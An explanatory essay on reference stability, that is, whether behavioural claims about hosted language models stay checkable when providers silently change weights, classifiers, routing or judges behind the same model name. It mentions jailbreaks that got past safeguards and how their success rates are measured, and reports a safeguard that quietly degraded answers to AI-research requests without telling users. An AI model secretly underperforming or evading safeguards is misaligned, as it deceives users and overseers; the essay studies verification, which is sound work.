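# Reference stability and the verification of behavioural claims about deployed language models

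## What a later check of a hosted model takes for granted

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers. Outsiders don't have a copy of the model, so they use it by sending requests to an *endpoint*, the network address at which the provider answers. Each request includes the name of the model they want. Researchers and auditors still publish claims about how such models behave, and other people rely on those claims and sometimes try to confirm them. Suppose that in March a group sends a set of harmful requests to a named model and reports that the model refuses 92% of them. In June a second group sends the same requests under the same model name and finds that 88% are refused.

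The second result counts against the first only if both groups measured the same system, or systems that are the same in the respects that matter. The name in the request (the *identifier*) did not change between March and June, but a provider can change nearly everything behind a name without changing the name. *Reference stability* is the property that an identifier leads to the same system throughout a stated period and for a stated group of users. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that security researchers could take this property for granted in conventional software because its makers had built it in, and that hosted AI systems lack it.

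A refusal rate is one kind of *behavioural claim*, a statement about how a model responds. Calibration claims concern whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right. Jailbreak claims concern prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards, and typically give the share of attempts that obtained a forbidden answer. These claims all come from much the same procedure, in which someone sends many requests to a model name, labels the responses and publishes a number. Anyone who later wants to test that number with a *re-check* has to send requests to the same name.

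### What sits behind a model name

It is natural to think of a model name as standing for a file of weights, the numbers that training produces. Users meet more than that. As the 2026 conference abstract *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* puts it, evaluators typically report results for a model artifact, while users interact with a deployed system that includes prompts, moderation layers, hosting arrangements and routing rules. Ristea and Mavroudis call the whole arrangement a *configuration*, and count in it any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. Each component could turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse:

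| Layer | What it is | How a change could alter a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Further training makes the model keener to please, and it answers a borderline request that it used to decline |
| System prompt | The provider's standing instructions, placed ahead of the user's text | A new line about helping security professionals opens up some requests about malware |
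| Classifiers and filters | Smaller models that screen requests and responses | A stricter classifier blocks a request that the model itself would have answered |
| Retrieval | Documents that the system adds to the request | An added page contains alarming text, and the classifier reacts to the page |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as web search | With search available, the model points to published material where it used to decline |
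| Sampling settings | The rules for picking each next word, including how much randomness to allow | More randomness brings up the rarer of two possible replies more often |
| Serving software | The code that runs the weights | A bug discards the likeliest first word of "I can't help with that", and the reply goes another way |
| Hardware | The chips | Chips round numbers differently, and a near tie between refusing and answering falls the other way |
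| Routing | The rules that decide which server or model answers | A flagged request goes to an older model with its own habits of refusal |

Many of these layers have changed while the model's name stayed the same, and providers have documented the changes. The best-known change to weights was to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that ChatGPT users found the model unusually agreeable in April 2025. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and rolled it back within four days. The model was labelled "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

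For refusals, though, the layers around the weights can matter more than the weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it released the same underlying model under a second name, Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Nobody could have predicted either version's refusal rate from the weights alone. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 as touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the reply. A group that tried to measure Fable 5's refusals on such requests in Anthropic's apps was therefore largely measuring those of Opus 4.8.

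The safeguards on Fable 5 then changed several times. One of them originally limited the model's effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic made this safeguard visible after an outcry, and flagged requests then openly fell back to Opus 4.8. A person labelling responses might well have marked the earlier, quietly weakened answers as compliance and the later fallbacks as something else.

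The next change came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign coding requests. An accurate report of that jailbreak written before the suspension would therefore have failed a re-check in July, even though neither the report nor the re-check was mistaken. In August, Anthropic deployed a retrained biology classifier, still without changing the model's name. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing.

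Two groups who check a model on the same day may still test different systems if they reach it through different companies or products. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the August classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on the 6th, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry "to follow", so groups using different providers that day could have encountered different classifiers. The same page says the classifiers review everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI models, a filter that OpenAI's own service does not have. A change can also affect only one product. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the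 default reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model thinks before it answers) in its coding tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the programming interface and the weights were unaffected.

The result of a later check can also depend on the checker's account. OpenAI tells API users that extra safety checks can depend on the request and on the account's recent activity. Its *Cyber Safety* documentation says that requests resembling cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 as a fallback, and offers a trusted-access scheme for people who need to avoid such interruptions. Measuring refusals can mean sending several hundred harmful requests in an afternoon, which is the kind of activity these checks are meant to catch. The measurement itself may therefore cause the last hundred requests to meet a different configuration from the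 first hundred.

Hosted models sometimes change in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August 2025. Because the routing was "sticky", a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again, so two people testing in the same hour could have had quite different experiences. A second fault, in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the degradation that users were reporting.

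### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis give all this a compact formal statement. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of identifiers and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of configurations. A *resolution* is a mapping

$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

from identifiers to configurations, where $\bot$ stands for "no configuration at all". In the opening case the identifier $i$ is the model name, and $r$ is whatever the provider's machinery does with a request that carries it. Since a hosted service can send the same name to different places on different occasions, they also write $r(i;c)$, where $c$ is a single observation: this request, at this time, from this account.

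A resolution is *stable* for an identifier over a context $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every observation $c$ in $C$. The context can be a time window, a jurisdiction, a population of users or some combination. For the 92% and 88% results it has to run from March to June and take in both groups, with their accounts and regions. If the provider retuned a classifier in April, stability fails over that context. It may have held over a narrower one, say the afternoon on which the first group did its testing. Whether a name is stable is therefore not a question with an answer until someone specifies for whom and for how long. (Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as failing when the configurations are "materially" different, and how much difference is material is a further question.)

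A claim about $i$, for use in $C$, is *bound* if the resolution is stable for $i$ over $C$ and $r(i) \neq \bot$. Otherwise it is *unbound*. The second condition is needed because a name that fails for everyone throughout $C$ always resolves to $\bot$, which counts as stable under the definition. Fable 5 was in that state while Anthropic had it suspended. Its name was stable, but nobody could use it to check a claim about the model. The 92% claim is bound only if the name kept resolving to the March configuration for everyone the first group meant to inform.

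By the letter of the definition, a claim is bound whenever the configuration in fact stayed the same. But Ristea and Mavroudis also explain an unbound claim as one for which no procedure available to a later party reliably recovers the configuration, which concerns what people can find out. If the provider changed nothing between March and June but offered no evidence of that, the 92% claim is bound under the definition, yet the second group has no way to tell. The group can see only responses, any metadata the provider attaches to them, and public documentation, not $r$, so a checker in its position needs evidence that the configuration stayed the same as well as the stability itself.

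### Two assertions in one claim

Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim such as "The model refuses 92% of these requests" into two parts. The *substantive* part is that some configuration was tested and refused 92% of the requests. The *referential* part is that other interactions through the same name, within the context, reach that configuration. Either part can be false while the other is true.

If the referential part holds, the second group's 88% has three possible explanations: the first group got it wrong, the two groups measured differently (for example, by using different rules for what counts as a refusal), or the gap is due to chance, the likelihood of which depends on how many requests they sent. The second group can investigate each of these. If the referential part fails, the first group may have been right about the March configuration and the second right about the June one, in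 which case their results don't conflict. The second group cannot tell from its 88% alone whether the referential part holds.

A matching result would not confirm the claim either. Even if the second group had also found 92%, the provider might have changed the weights in a way that lowered refusals and the classifier in a way that raised them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The second group would have learned only about the June system, when the claim was about the March one.

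The substantive part also depends on some stability during the hours or days of the first measurement. If half the first group's requests reached a configuration that refuses 96% and half reached one that refuses 88%, the group would report 92%, a rate that neither configuration had. A re-check that happened to reach only the second configuration would find 88%. The misrouting that Anthropic described in 2025 shows that this can happen, though at 0.8% of requests the effect on a refusal rate would be too small to notice.

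Ristea and Mavroudis call reference stability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for substantive claims". Taken literally, that is too strong, since by their own account an unbound claim may be correct about the system that somebody evaluated. Stability is instead necessary for reusing the claim. Regulators face this problem as much as researchers do. The European Commission opened proceedings after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Nobody doubts that it could, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy.

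Software engineers have dealt with the same problem to varying degrees. Git, the version-control system, names each commit (a saved state of a project) by a hash, a short string computed from the content itself. The identifier is stable because changing the content produces a different hash. Maintainers use a Git tag, such as the label on a release, to mark a fixed point, but they can move or delete it, so its stability depends on their promise. A branch follows the newest commit, so it is not stable over any long period. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, relies on published versions not changing. Each entry lists the affected versions of a product, so readers can tell whether it concerns their copy. A model name that the provider may point at newer versions works like a branch. A dated name that the provider describes as fixed works like a tag, and how far providers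 keep that promise is an empirical question. Outsiders cannot compute a hash for either, because they do not have the weights, the prompt or the classifier.

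## How much has to stay the same

The case for treating reference stability as a precondition of re-checking runs in four steps:

1. A re-check counts against a claim only if it measures the thing that the claim is about.
2. Outsiders can reach that thing only through its identifier.
3. By the time of the re-check, the identifier may lead somewhere else.
4. So a re-check that disagrees with a claim does not refute it.

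A re-check has to measure the same thing as the original check, and it can fail to do so even when the provider has changed nothing. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a variant of chess in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. During the game, the model also gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Joshi compared its errors with those of a forecaster who considers every remaining piece equally likely. With the measurement set-up of an earlier study, the model did clearly worse than this forecaster, by 0.053 on the error scale. With a rebuilt set-up, under the same model name on the same day, the deficit was 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. Six things differed between the set-ups, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. One was the thinking setting,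 which is part of the configuration even though the person sending the request chooses it. A checker can therefore end up testing a different configuration through their own choices.

The identifier is almost the only means outsiders have of telling which system produced a response. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public way to trace a model's response back to the system that its safety evaluation describes, and found none at any of nine providers. A model's behaviour also gives some evidence. The method in *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies which of 94 models is answering, with 92.5% accuracy, from forty one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". It is much less useful for detecting a change in configuration, since a new safety classifier would hardly affect the answers to such prompts.

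The third step says only that the identifier *may* lead elsewhere, and how often it does matters a good deal. Wholesale substitution looks uncommon: in *Forty Questions*, 92 of 96 endpoints identified as the model they claimed to serve. But *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists "model ambiguity" among the pitfalls of security research, because one model name can cover several internal versions. Sometimes the provider announces the switch. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, cites a Google changelog of 8 October 2026 according to which requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. Names are also unreliable across hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 34 pairs of providers serving nominally the same model, and in ten pairs the outputs were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. (The paper's own gloss, that they differ more than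 distinct models "typically do", is too strong for that threshold.)

A failed re-check is evidence against a claim, even though it does not refute the claim on its own. The evidence is stronger when the model is unlikely to have changed between the two checks. The second group's 88% would have been stronger evidence against the 92% claim if the group had sent its requests an hour after the first group, rather than three months after.

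The same reasoning weakens the evidence from a re-check that agrees with the original result. In Facchini's study, language models played the part of a venture capital fund and decided how much to invest in a startup, while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. In September 2025 Mistral's model gave founders from elite universities 24,084 euros more on average. A year later its successor gave them 19,691 euros more, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). An auditor who had checked only that gap might have reported a successful replication, but the two models differed clearly across all nine effects that Facchini measured (p < 0.001).

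### "The same" and "not materially different"

Ristea and Mavroudis require the *same* configuration for a name to be stable but *materially different* ones for it to be unstable, so some cases meet neither definition. Suppose a provider moves a model to new chips, and the different rounding changes one word in every ten thousand. The name is not stable, because the configuration is no longer the same, but it is not unstable either, because the difference is not material.

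The strict wording comes from conventional software, where a hash either matches or doesn't, so nobody has to judge which changes are important. But nearly every hosted model would fail it. Facchini reports that OpenAI's documentation describes infrastructure changes a few times a year that can alter the output of an unchanged model. The looser wording allows ordinary maintenance, but someone then has to decide which changes are material to the claim being verified. For example, a politer style of refusal matters a great deal to a claim about tone but not to one about refusal rate.

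Ristea and Mavroudis define the set of configurations as those "relevant to some class of security claims", so one can reconcile them by counting two arrangements as a single configuration when they don't differ in any respect relevant to the claims in question. Nobody can then call a name stable without saying for which claims, for whom and for how long it is stable.

Regulators have the same difficulty. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance frameworks use terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely attach a behavioural threshold to them. They would replace this wording with three triggers: a change to any component of the deployment, a measurable drift in outputs, and a shift in a capability or refusals on a fixed set of tests. These triggers roughly match three degrees of sameness that a checker might ask for.

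### Three grades of sameness

Write $s$ for what the identifier reached when the first group measured it and $s'$ for what it reaches at the re-check.

- **Same configuration:** $s = s'$. Every layer is as it was.
- **Same output distribution:** $p_s(r \mid x) = p_{s'}(r \mid x)$ for every response $r$ and every prompt $x$ in some set. Any given response is as likely as before.
- **Same value:** $|q(s) - q(s')| \le \delta$, where $q$ is the claimed quantity, such as the refusal rate, and $\delta$ is the tolerance, the largest difference that the checker has agreed in advance to count as agreement.

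The same configuration gives the same output distribution, and the same output distribution gives the same value. The reverse does not hold, because new serving software can reproduce the old probabilities exactly, and two quite different models can refuse the same share of a test set.

A claim that two output distributions are the same has to specify the prompts. The simulations in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compare distributions on 25 short Wikipedia extracts that the model has to continue. This is a sensible way to find out whether a host has compressed a model's weights. But a provider could install a much stricter classifier for requests about explosives without changing any of those continuations.

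In practice output distributions will be close at best, so it helps to know how far a small difference can move the claimed number. The usual measure is total variation, which *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. Being refused is an event (provided the same judge, meaning whoever or whatever labels the responses, applies the same rule), so for any prompt $x$

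$$\left|\Pr_s(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \Pr_{s'}(\text{refusal} \mid x)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}\big(p_s(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{s'}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

If the total variation is at most 0.02 on every request in the test set, the refusal rate can change by at most 2 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The limit for ECE is twice as large, because an answer that moves from one band to another can change the gap in both.

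Jailbreak claims are more sensitive to small changes when the attacker can try again. Suppose an attack never works on $s$ and works 1% of the time on $s'$. The two distributions could be as little as 0.01 apart, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts on $s'$ succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%, compared with zero on $s$.

Which grade a claim needs depends on what people will use it for:

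| Claim | What has to stay the same | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 92% of these requests | The refusal rate, within the tolerance | Users care about the rate, whichever layer produces it |
| The model's ECE is 0.05 | The ECE, within the tolerance | The claim is about the average gap only |
| When the model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time | Accuracy at that level of confidence | A model 5 points overconfident throughout and one 5 points underconfident have the same ECE |
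| This jailbreak succeeds in 30% of attempts | The success rate of that attack, with the same number of tries | Other prompts don't enter into it |
| The safeguards hold against attackers in general | The output distribution on every prompt an attacker might use | Nobody can list those prompts, so in practice only the same configuration will do |
| The classifier, and not the model, causes the refusals | The configuration | Different arrangements can produce identical responses |
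| An auditor has certified this system | The configuration | The certificate concerns a particular system |

Most published claims about refusals and calibration require only that the value stay the same. But a checker who wants to report that it has must show this, and failing to find a difference isn't enough. When Joshi repeated the earlier study's measurement in a later period, the deficit was 0.017 smaller, with a confidence interval from 0.048 smaller to 0.016 larger. Joshi rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that nothing had changed, because there were too few data to tell.

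An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the tolerance. Facchini ran such tests on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated version that should stay fixed, after auditing it twice, a year apart. The preference for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 on a scale (Cohen's *d*) where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. Five of the nine effects, including this one, passed as unchanged with a tolerance of 0.20, but none did with a tolerance of 0.10. A joint test also found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), although no single change survived the strictest correction for multiple testing. The model had stayed the same enough for someone who wanted to know whether it still favoured elite founders by a moderate amount, but apparently not for someone relying on the whole set of nine effects.

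A failed equivalence test can mean either real change or too little data. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to models that mark essays, and none passed. In four of them, a measure of scoring agreement had demonstrably changed, while the fifth was inconclusive.

### Is this circular?

If a refusal claim needs only the refusal rate to stay the same, a checker has to find out whether the rate has changed, and the obvious way is to measure it. But when the second group measures it and gets 88%, it can't tell whether the rate has changed or the first group got it wrong. If every disagreement showed that the system had changed, no claim could ever fail a re-check. A matching re-check would also be circular if the match itself were taken to show that the system was the same.

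Evidence of sameness that doesn't depend on the disputed number can settle whether the model changed. The stricter grades are therefore useful even for claims that don't strictly need them. If the provider can show that the configuration is identical, then the model's refusal rate is identical too, and the gap between 92% and 88% must come from chance or from somebody's method. Several existing tests for change in the output distribution can provide similar evidence if they cover the right prompts.

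A change in the configuration doesn't show that the refusal rate has changed. Anthropic's August classifier for biology changed what Fable 5 did with biology requests, but it may have had no effect on requests about fraud. A checker who learns of an update has a possible explanation for a disagreement, but still has to ask whether that update could have changed the refusal rate by that much.

### When a name leads to two configurations at once

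So far the identifier has led to one configuration at a time. Suppose instead that an endpoint splits its traffic equally between configuration A, which refuses 96% of a test set, and configuration B, which refuses 84%. A group that sends enough requests will find that the endpoint refuses 90%. Later the provider sends 80% of the traffic to A and 20% to B, perhaps because it has more of the right servers free. Now the endpoint refuses

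$$0.8 \times 96\% + 0.2 \times 84\% = 93.6\%.$$

With a tolerance of two points the re-check fails, though neither A nor B has changed in any way.

Under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, this name was unstable from the start, because different requests in the same hour reached different configurations. The original 90% was therefore unbound on the day it was published. It still accurately described the service as a whole, and a re-check would have found 90% again if the split had stayed at 50/50. One could instead treat A, B and the split as a single configuration, since Ristea and Mavroudis include routing in their list of components. The change of split is then a change of configuration. Either treatment works as long as everyone says which they are using.

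The average may not describe anyone's experience. If routing is sticky, a customer whose requests always go to B gets 84%, however the provider divides the rest of its traffic.

Other quantities mix in less obvious ways. Suppose both configurations report 80% confidence in every answer, but A is right 90% of the time and B 70%. At an equal split, the endpoint is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, though neither configuration is. At 80/20 it is right 86% of the time, which gives a calibration error of six points even though neither configuration has changed. The same change in split reduces the single-attempt success rate of a jailbreak that always works on B and never on A from 50% to 20%. If the attacker can make ten attempts and the provider routes each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99.9% to 89%.

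### Claims about a service

The split suggests an objection to the whole precondition argument. Perhaps behavioural claims were always about the service, and we shouldn't look for one configuration behind them. Joshi writes that "an identifier addresses a service, not an artefact", and *LLM Judges as Raters* presents its version comparisons only as claims about hosted endpoints, meaning the weights and serving software together.

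It is reasonable to make the claim about the service, because such a claim doesn't require the weights to stay the same and can average over several configurations. But "the service refuses 90% of these requests" can mean two things. It may be a report on March, in which case a June measurement bears on it only if the service has continued to behave as it did in March, and the original problem returns. Or it may be a standing claim that whatever has this name will refuse about 90%. A June result of 80% refutes the standing claim, regardless of what the provider changed in between. The precondition argument doesn't apply here, because the claim is about whatever the name refers to.

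A group that measured the service in March had evidence only about March. People who want a claim to hold over time usually have to do something to keep it true. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that companies building on hosted models write down how the model may behave in their application, test updates against those rules and block any update that fails. Under this arrangement, a failed re-check is a breach, whatever caused it. A company can block an update only if the provider still offers the older version.

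Anyone making a claim about a service also has to specify which one. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) examined the scores that xAI's Grok 4 gave when asked to assess ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025 the scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the programming interface the mean was 24.8 on both occasions. The study attributes the shift on the website to an undocumented configuration change, but has only indirect evidence for this. Whatever the cause, the claim that Grok 4 was stable over those two weeks would have been true only of the programming interface.

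### Claims about a whole range of configurations

Some claims are meant to cover many systems. The preference for elite founders appeared in all sixteen of Facchini's runs, across five providers and thirteen months, including runs on models that had replaced the ones first tested. Someone who says "current language models favour founders from elite universities" has little reason to worry about which configuration answered on a given day.

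However, only the direction of the effect stayed the same. Its size varied from 0.17 to 0.88, and DeepSeek's newer model favoured elite founders mainly by funding them more often, while its predecessor had mainly given them more money. A claim about a range of models usually has to be vaguer than a claim about one system, and it needs evidence from across the range. The 92% in the opening case came from one model name, so it doesn't support a claim about a provider's models generally.

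Nor can anyone assume in advance that a finding will carry over. When Joshi used the rebuilt set-up to compare Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the older model again did worse than the even-handed forecaster and the newer one did better. (The two also belong to different product tiers, so the reversal may have little to do with age.)

### Whether closed models support predictions at all

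In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) take the more sweeping position that outsiders shouldn't draw conclusions about the future behaviour of closed models. Such conclusions assume that a model's past outputs are informative about a later model with the same label. But providers change and retire models, and seldom disclose the hardware or software details that also affect results. The researchers therefore argue that findings about a closed model reliably apply only to the particular runs that produced them. A provider could lessen the problem by letting users specify an exact version, keeping it available and giving trustworthy assurances about both, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does all this. They recommend using open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep, wherever possible.

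One run is enough to prove that something can happen, so "this system produced instructions for making a nerve agent" remains true as a statement about the past even if nobody can ever reproduce the result. Closed models are the right thing to study when the subject is the deployed product, as in research on harm to users. Many claims about refusals and jailbreaks are about the deployed product, so testing an open-weight model instead would answer a different question.

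Their conclusion about prediction seems too strong. A model's past behaviour can still be some guide to its present behaviour, even if the model has changed under the same name. For hosted models, there is at least a little evidence of how good a guide it is. Facchini retested six models five weeks after they were tested in September 2026. Three showed no clear change. Claude Fable 5.1 had clearly changed, with its preference for elite founders rising from 0.71 to 0.88. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was ambiguous because its results had already fluctuated within a single run, and Google had redirected the sixth name to a newer model. Joshi's older finding recurred on new games under the original set-up.

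That is a small sample, and the three models with no detectable change may still have changed. But Michaelov and colleagues are right that a provider's label alone doesn't justify a prediction. Whoever makes the prediction has to give a reason to think the relevant behaviour has persisted, and predicting a precise refusal rate requires a better reason than predicting that a model will refuse most of the time.

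## Writing the claim so that others can check it

The second group in the opening case can repeat the first group's measurement only if the first group wrote down what it did. Published papers often leave this out. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The team repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500, and reproduced two in part and none fully.

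Most of the obstacles, such as missing scripts and unrecorded software library versions, had nothing to do with language models. The only obstacle specific to hosted models was that OpenAI had withdrawn models that at least four of the 18 studies needed. The 85 papers also left out facts that nobody can recover later. Eight gave no model name more specific than something like "ChatGPT". Fifty gave the prompts, and only 29 gave the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word.

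In one of the three outright failures, the original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but didn't specify the version of GPT-4. Angermeir and colleagues used gpt-4-0613 and got between about 46% and 55%. The paper doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the original result was wrong, whether it came from another version, or whether the rebuilt software caused the difference.

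Readers also cannot rely on a conference's approval. The Association for Computing Machinery awards a badge to papers when reviewers judge their code and data reusable, but a year later half of the papers with this badge failed to meet its conditions. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of 640 papers, proposes replacing yes-or-no badges with a graded scale.

### The quantity behind the number

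Before deciding what to record, the first group has to decide what its 92% is a measurement of. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, borrow a distinction from statistics. The *estimand* is the quantity somebody wants to know, and the *estimate* is the number they obtained. Their paper is about the success rates of jailbreaks, but the same reasoning works for refusals. The estimand is then

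$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P;\phi);\,P) = 1\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is a prompt drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, all the harmful requests that the claim covers. $L(P;\phi)$ is the system's response under the settings $\phi$, such as the temperature and system prompt. The function $s$ equals 1 if the response is a refusal under the group's written definition. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, so the group sends a limited number of prompts, has a judge $J$ label the responses in place of $s$, and reports the share labelled as refusals.

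Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two such estimates is meaningful if two conditions hold. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. *Measurement validity* means that each estimate soundly measures its own estimand.

The March and June groups should use the same $\mathcal{D}$, the same $s$ and the same choice of settings, so that only the system's behaviour can differ. They also need the same rule for combining responses. Suppose each group sends every prompt five times, and each response independently has a 92% chance of being a refusal. Then 92% of responses are refusals, but the model refuses all five times on only 66% of prompts, and at least three times on 99.5%. If the model instead always refuses 92% of the prompts and never refuses the rest, all three rules give 92%. Someone who has only the final percentage therefore can't convert one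 kind of refusal rate into another.

One published comparison made this mistake when it credited a jailbreak method with an 89% success rate and its rival with 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got only one response. They also tested two Llama 2 models at various temperatures. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose with temperature. So an unreported temperature may hardly matter when success is measured on a single response, but matter a great deal when one harmful response in many tries counts as success.

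Validity can fail even when both groups follow the same procedure. If the judge recognises a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of the true refusals (the true positive rate) and wrongly labels a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of the other responses as refusals (the false positive rate), the measured rate will on average be

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose the true refusal rate is 92% in both months. In March the judge recognises 99% of refusals and mislabels 10% of other responses as refusals, so the first group measures 91.9%. By June the model has started to decline more gently and suggest a harmless alternative, and the judge recognises only 95% of refusals. The second group therefore measures 88.2%, although neither the true rate nor the judge has changed. Judge errors have also differed between models. In tests of one jailbreak, both judges often mistook a distinctive safe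 behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

A checker therefore sometimes has to change the procedure to keep measuring the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in English and French, which calls for one definition and two sets of tests. Similarly, if a provider starts to signal refusals with a status code instead of a written apology, a judge that searches for apologies needs a new rule. The definition of a refusal has to stay fixed, and so does anything it refers to. A definition based on "requests that violate the provider's usage policy" needs to include the policy's date, since OpenAI, for example, has changed its policy several times.

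### Recording the system and the requests

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report the exact model name and version, the date of the run and every setting they chose. It recommends reporting default settings too, because a provider may later change them. Researchers must also publish all their prompts unless confidentiality prevents it, and should publish the full log of prompts and responses. The guidelines cite work in which changes to prompt formatting alone moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

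Some providers attach a *fingerprint* to each response, a label for the system that produced it. Baltes and colleagues recommend recording it. Even a complete record can't restore a system that the provider has replaced, but it can help someone who checks the claim later work out what kind of difference they are seeing.

A claim about a hosted model also needs to state the endpoint, region and account type, since customers using the same model name can get different filters. When Ristea and Mavroudis monitored several OpenAI models for two months, they sent every request from one US account and one IP address, with the same prompt and settings, so any variation in the responses had to come from OpenAI's side. If one group tests a model through an account with special access for security research and doesn't report it, a group that later repeats the test could easily mistake a difference between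 accounts for a change over time.

The evaluator needs a rule for failed requests, because an empty reply may be a refusal or the result of an overloaded server. In Alseelawi and Aljumaily's *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, the testing program retries an empty reply up to twice with a higher length limit and logs each attempt. The developers count a refusal as such only when it is deterministic. They became careful after technical failures gave two of their published runs scores near zero on one half of the test, and they publicly withdrew both runs. They also store every raw response, identify the exact version of the testing code and give each run a hash. The hash lets anyone confirm that nobody has altered the score since publication, but not that the score was originally correct.

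The first group should also state how far a later result may differ from its own, and do so before anyone has a second result. Otherwise its members can decide after seeing 88% that a four-point difference is close enough, and a critic can decide that one point would have been too many. The group should say for whom and for how long it means the claim to hold, so that readers know whether the claim describes only March or is meant to remain true of the service. If the group hopes that somebody will later test whether the system itself has changed, it should collect baseline samples for that test during the same days.

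### When the judge is a hosted model

Many evaluators use a hosted language model as the judge. The re-check then depends on two model names, and the provider of either can change which model the name refers to. The updates to essay-marking models in *LLM Judges as Raters* showed that this risk is real.

If the first group saved its responses, the second group can separate a change in the judge from a change in the model by having the June judge relabel the March responses. If the March rate falls from 92% to 89%, the judge accounts for three of the four points between the original March rate and the June rate of 88%, leaving a difference of one point. The original labels alone would not be enough for this comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their own case study because the logs from earlier work were too coarse to reanalyse. About 8% of the saved responses in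 this example may contain the harmful material that the prompts asked for, so the first group may have to restrict access to them.

An open-weight judge avoids much of the problem. The group can download the model and publish a hash of the weights, so that anyone can later confirm they have the same file. The hash covers only the weights, so the group also has to publish the judge's instructions, its settings and the serving software. Baltes and colleagues warn that even then, identical settings don't always produce identical outputs. Scoring the saved responses twice will show how often the labels differ. Open-weight models often perform worse than the best hosted ones, but a slightly less accurate judge that stays fixed is usually better for comparing March with June, provided that somebody has measured its errors.

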